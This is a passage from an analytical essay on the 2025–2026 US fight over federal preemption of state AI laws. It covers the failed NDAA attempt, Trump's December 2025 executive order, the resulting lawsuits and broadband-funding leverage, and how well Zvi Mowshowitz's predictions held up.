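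Some of Hammond's evidence was weak. He had seen no sign that Colorado's act hindered developers, but the act was not yet in force. He also believed that powerful AI is very hard to contain and that advanced systems would eventually do the compliance work themselves. Mowshowitz agreed that compliance costs would not contain powerful AI. That makes a patchwork of state laws less worrying, but it also suggests that laws of this kind would offer little protection against the catastrophe Mowshowitz fears.

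### How the attempt failed

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption to the defense bill late in the process. In *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie pointed out that the House and Senate had each passed a version without it. Scalise had not released any text, or even an overview of how much state law he wanted to override or for how long.

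President Trump backed him on November 18. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote in a post quoted by *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, warning that China would otherwise catch up easily. According to Transformer, the post reportedly came hours after a meeting with Nathan Leamer, who runs the lobbying group Build American AI. Trump asked for a federal standard that would protect children and prevent censorship. Mowshowitz replied that everyone wanted a federal framework and asked what would be in it.

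Supporters had a harder time finding votes than in the summer because the defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes in the Senate, and so at least seven Democrats. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Senate Democrats would block the measure. He cited Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to run an espionage campaign, and called any moratorium on state safeguards a threat to national security.

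Republicans were divided as well. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters he was opposed. Senators Mike Rounds and Josh Hawley opposed using the defense bill, as did three governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida, Spencer Cox of Utah and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. DeSantis called the proposal "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from acting on political censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centers' use of power and water. Mowshowitz thought that DeSantis was overlooking the most important dangers but that his instincts were "not wrong". More than 200 lawmakers urged congressional leaders to drop the provision, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

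A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that opposed preemption, found 57% of voters against the measure, 19% in favor and 24% unsure, according to the group's *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption* (2025). Trump voters opposed it by 43% to 25%, and Harris voters by 70% to 14%. The question concerned a provision in "a military spending bill that would block states from regulating artificial intelligence" and did not mention federal rules to replace the state ones. The poll is therefore good evidence that voters disliked what Scalise appeared to be offering, but not of how they would have received a deal like Ball's. The group also claimed majorities against the measure "across parties", although only a plurality of Trump voters opposed it.

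Meanwhile, the industry was trying to make opposition politically risky. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Mowshowitz thought the attack could backfire by drawing attention to Bores and giving him a popular cause.

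On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the "best place" for preemption and said Republicans would look elsewhere. The final bill did not include preemption. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* blamed the opening offer from Scalise and Senator Ted Cruz, which lacked a meaningful federal standard. The two were probably open to negotiation, but their offer had united child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon's wing of the MAGA movement and the left around Bernie Sanders against them.

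Mowshowitz gave a harsher account in that week's post. He wrote that the attempt appeared to be dead and that Cruz and Scalise had wanted the federal framework to contain nothing. He allowed that they might have accepted some protections for children, exceptions for intellectual property, or even a version of SB 53, "up to a point". His charge fits the public record, since they never published a framework, but he was only guessing how far they would have gone in private.

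He also noted that the stock market had barely reacted to the defeat. He argued that either investors had expected it, or preemption did not matter to the value of AI companies, in which case the country did not need it. The first explanation is enough, because Axios had been calling the effort a long shot. Share prices are also poor evidence about the small startups that supporters of preemption said they wanted to protect.

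Mowshowitz expected Republicans to try again with every must-pass bill until the 2026 elections, and to keep offering almost nothing in return. The next move came from Trump, who bypassed Congress by signing the December order nine days after Scalise's concession. The Obernolte–Trahan draft later offered considerably more than Mowshowitz had expected.

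## What did he make of the signed order, and were his predictions right?

Mowshowitz thought the order Trump signed on December 11 was slightly softer than the leaked draft but still offered no federal rules to replace the state laws it targeted. He expected most of it to fail in court, but above all he expected it to "quietly do nothing". A year later, his prediction that it would do nothing looks good. His prediction about the courts is harder to judge, because the best-documented rulings are preliminary and come from lawsuits that a company filed, not the government.

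### The "ONE RULE" announcement

On Monday, December 8, six days after Scalise gave up on the defense bill, Trump announced that he would sign a "ONE RULE" executive order on AI. The newsletter post *Friendly Fire* quotes his warning that AI would be "DESTROYED IN ITS INFANCY" if 50 states, "many of them bad actors", could regulate it.

In that week's post, Mowshowitz called the single rulebook "a blank sheet of paper." He wrote that there was no federal framework and never had been, so this was preemption "fully without replacement."

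Sacks had defended the plan with a list of "4 Cs". The signed order appears to name the same four, calling for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyrights and safeguards communities. Mowshowitz took Sacks to be arguing that existing law already covered all four, and called that claim absurd. He objected more strongly that none of the four concerns the dangers of the most advanced models, and he concluded that Sacks wanted to destroy every attempt to require transparency from the companies building them. That conclusion is harsher than Sacks's record supports, since Sacks had said that SB 53 was not bad by itself.

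Mowshowitz did not expect the order to curtail state laws. His legal sources considered the constitutional challenges to them extremely weak, and he noted that similar orders on climate policy seemed to have had no effect. He thought only the threat to withhold money from states was likely to matter, and that the courts would very probably rule it illegal. He saw the order mainly as a way for an administration that "hates to lose" to save face. The administration had also just decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China, which he thought made it much harder to argue that state laws would help China catch up.

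### What changed between the draft and the order

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the official text in the Federal Register, kept most of the draft's mechanisms. Commerce's list of "onerous" state laws, its notice on BEAD funds and the FTC's policy statement were due by March 11, 2026. The FCC's 90 days would begin only when Commerce published its list, so a delay at Commerce would also delay the FCC.

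The rhetoric changed more. The signed order dropped the attack on SB 53 and the accusation of "fear-based regulatory capture", which echoed Sacks's dispute with Anthropic. Colorado's act is now the only state law it singles out, and a complaint about "ideological bias" replaced the one about DEI.

The largest change of substance was in section 8, on the proposal for Congress. Sacks and the president's science and technology adviser would write it, and it could not recommend preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

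- child safety;
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms;
- state governments' own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

These exceptions apply only to the proposal. Nothing in the order stops the Task Force from suing over a state's child safety law, or Commerce from putting one on its list.

Mowshowitz discussed the signed text on December 18. He acknowledged several improvements, including the removal of the attack on SB 53, the new exceptions, and clearer legal language on reviewing state laws. He also counted the removal of "uniform" from the policy section as an improvement, but that change matters little because section 8 still calls for a "uniform Federal policy framework". He compared the softening to a thief planning to take all your lunch money and then taking only some of it.

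His complaints about the draft's language had lost much of their force, but his main objections still applied. Officials could still withhold money from a state even if no court had struck down its law. The proposal to Congress still had no deadline, so preemption would come first and a framework later, if ever.

### The case for the order

Neil Chilson, whose account of the 99–1 Senate vote Mowshowitz had partly accepted that summer, thought the exceptions answered the charge that the order threatened state protections for children. He argued that only Congress can preempt an otherwise legal state law, so only the order's proposal to Congress could endanger those protections. Bullock replied that nobody was worried about the proposal. Congress can ignore it, but the sections on lawsuits and grants contain no exception for child safety.

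Mowshowitz agreed with Bullock and called the threat to withhold funds "de facto preemption". Chilson was right about the formal law, but Bullock and Mowshowitz made the stronger case about the effects. A state that agrees not to enforce a law while it receives a grant has effectively suspended that law. In the administration's favor, it said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That assurance went further than the order's text.

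A supporter's newsletter post, *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, described the order as an attempt to slow the flood of state laws "without overreaching". The title suggests a more modest standard of success than winning in court. Legislators who expect a federal lawsuit or the loss of a grant have a reason to write narrower bills, even if the government would probably lose in court.

The order also addresses a real problem. Its drafters argued that state laws sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders, and state legislators have little reason to consider the costs their rules impose on people elsewhere. Mowshowitz himself called Colorado's law "plausibly unconstitutional in various ways". But the order does not single out laws with large costs outside the state, so the Commerce Department could list one whose effects were almost entirely local.

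Mowshowitz also argued that the technology industry had not asked for the order. Apart from a16z, he saw no companies actively supporting it, and he had seen no sign that Google, OpenAI or even Meta wanted it. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that a moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta in the summer. The companies may have wanted the result but not to be associated with this way of getting it.

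a16z had meanwhile published its own proposal for a federal framework. Mowshowitz applauded the firm for making a tangible offer, then summarized it as "nothing, except also give us money". States could no longer regulate AI except by enforcing existing law and settling some local questions. In return, children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI products, and the federal government would measure whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers might have to disclose basic facts such as who built a model, when they released it and which languages it supports. The proposal also asked for public money for training, research and a national institute to provide AI infrastructure and data.

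Mowshowitz's verdict of "nothing" is unfair to the rules for children, which would create real duties. It is reasonable on frontier safety, because none of those disclosures would show how a developer guards against a catastrophe.

### The lawsuits

The Justice Department created the Task Force on January 9, 2026. WLF noted in June that the department was the only agency to meet its deadline. ABC News reported in mid-June that the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state over an AI law or withheld any money.

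In August the Justice Department filed in support of a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The technology adds realistic nudity to a picture that did not contain it, and the ban set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI argued that the ban restricted speech based on its content and so violated the First Amendment.

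A federal judge refused to block Minnesota's law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favored the state. xAI has appealed. The ruling is a setback for the administration, but it does little to confirm Mowshowitz's view of the law, because the judge relied mostly on delay and harm and did not settle the free-speech question.

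A California case bears more directly on his scorn for the First Amendment objection to safety disclosures, though it concerns disclosures about training data. xAI is challenging a state law that requires AI companies to reveal what their training data includes. A district court denied the company an injunction, and in July 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The denial favors Mowshowitz's side, but the appeal is a serious test because a16z had cited the Ninth Circuit's social media rulings.

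Addicting Info's October 2026 explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* also describes a court fight over Colorado's act. Colorado has replaced that act, so the dispute may settle little about the laws that remain.

Neither xAI ruling decided the argument Bullock had called meritless, that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. The early results support Mowshowitz's predictions about the lawsuits, but there is no final judgment.

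### The broadband money

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, missed its March deadline. It said it needed more time to review comments and hear from state broadband officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the missed deadlines were raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

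On June 30 NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In early September NTIA said it would direct some of the remaining $21 billion to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had not been eligible for the previous year's bidding. Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* that more guidance on non-deployment funds would not come right away. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that at the end of the month states were still waiting to learn how they could use all of their money.

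The delay weakened the threat, because states without AI laws were waiting for the same money. It also meant that Mowshowitz's prediction that courts would reject the funding condition was not clearly tested. Still, the money gave more leverage than it had seemed to in November 2025, when states widely expected to lose it.

A dispute over other conditions suggests he was right to take the money more seriously than the lawsuits. California had until November 1, 2026 to accept a $1.42 billion BEAD grant for building networks. According to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026), accepting it would prevent the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state took the money but disputed the conditions, saying it still wanted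 to enforce its rules on net neutrality and carriers of last resort.

Those rules have nothing to do with AI. But Bullock had expected California to be among the states best able to withstand a funding threat, and even California did not turn the grant down. If Commerce attaches an AI condition, other states may also accept the money and contest the terms later.

### The agencies

The FTC published its proposed policy statement in July 2026, almost four months late. Arnold & Porter (2026) explained that the commission would pursue companies that distort their AI systems' outputs toward undisclosed objectives, including ideological ones, instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) used Colorado's act as its example of a state law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs, and argued that federal law impliedly preempts such a law to the extent they conflict.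 Commissioners approved the notice 2–0 and took comments until July 31.

Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law. Another weakness of the theory is that, if the deception lies in hiding an objective from users, a company could presumably obey both a state law and the FTC Act by telling users what it had changed. That would leave much less conflict for preemption to resolve.

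The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw its proposed statement. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced, and that the statement would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. The order had raised a similar objection to state disclosure laws, telling Commerce to look for First Amendment violations in them.

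These objections support Mowshowitz's quick dismissal of the theory, but the policy is only a proposal. As of June, Commerce had not published its list of onerous laws, so the countdown to the FCC's deadline had not started.

### The states kept legislating

New York enacted the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed his order. States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to MultiState figures cited by S&P Global. A policy director at the Future of Privacy Forum told ABC News that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

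Bill counts are weak evidence here, as they were when supporters of preemption cited 1,000 bills. Illinois is a better example. Its legislature passed a frontier safety bill almost unanimously, and the bill had reached Governor JB Pritzker by mid-June. It borrowed from the California and New York laws and also required an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies. When asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said "we're pretty independent".

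Legislators did retreat from broader measures, such as those holding developers accountable for bias. ABC News attributed this to governors who had vetoed or derailed bills they considered too onerous. Colorado had also postponed its act months before the order. The order may have deterred legislators from introducing some bills, which would be hard to detect, but Mowshowitz was right that it would not stop states from regulating AI.

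The Illinois vote counts against another of his predictions, that the administration's hostility would polarize the issue further. At least in that state, Republicans and Democrats voted together for the kind of law the draft order had attacked.

### Back to Congress

Mowshowitz had also doubted that the promised federal framework would ever be "real". On March 20, 2026, the White House published legislative recommendations. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that conflicted with its approach and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, according to ABC News. That is more than the "nothing" he had predicted, but the subjects are close to Sacks's four Cs and do not include catastrophic risk.

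The Obernolte–Trahan draft in June did cover that risk. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" dangers, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". This broadly resembles the short moratorium with transparency rules that Mowshowitz had been willing to consider. The draft also shows that bipartisan negotiation was still possible after the order, though his warning about poisoning the well might have suggested otherwise. Key members of both parties nevertheless criticized the draft harshly.

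By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which is law and none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
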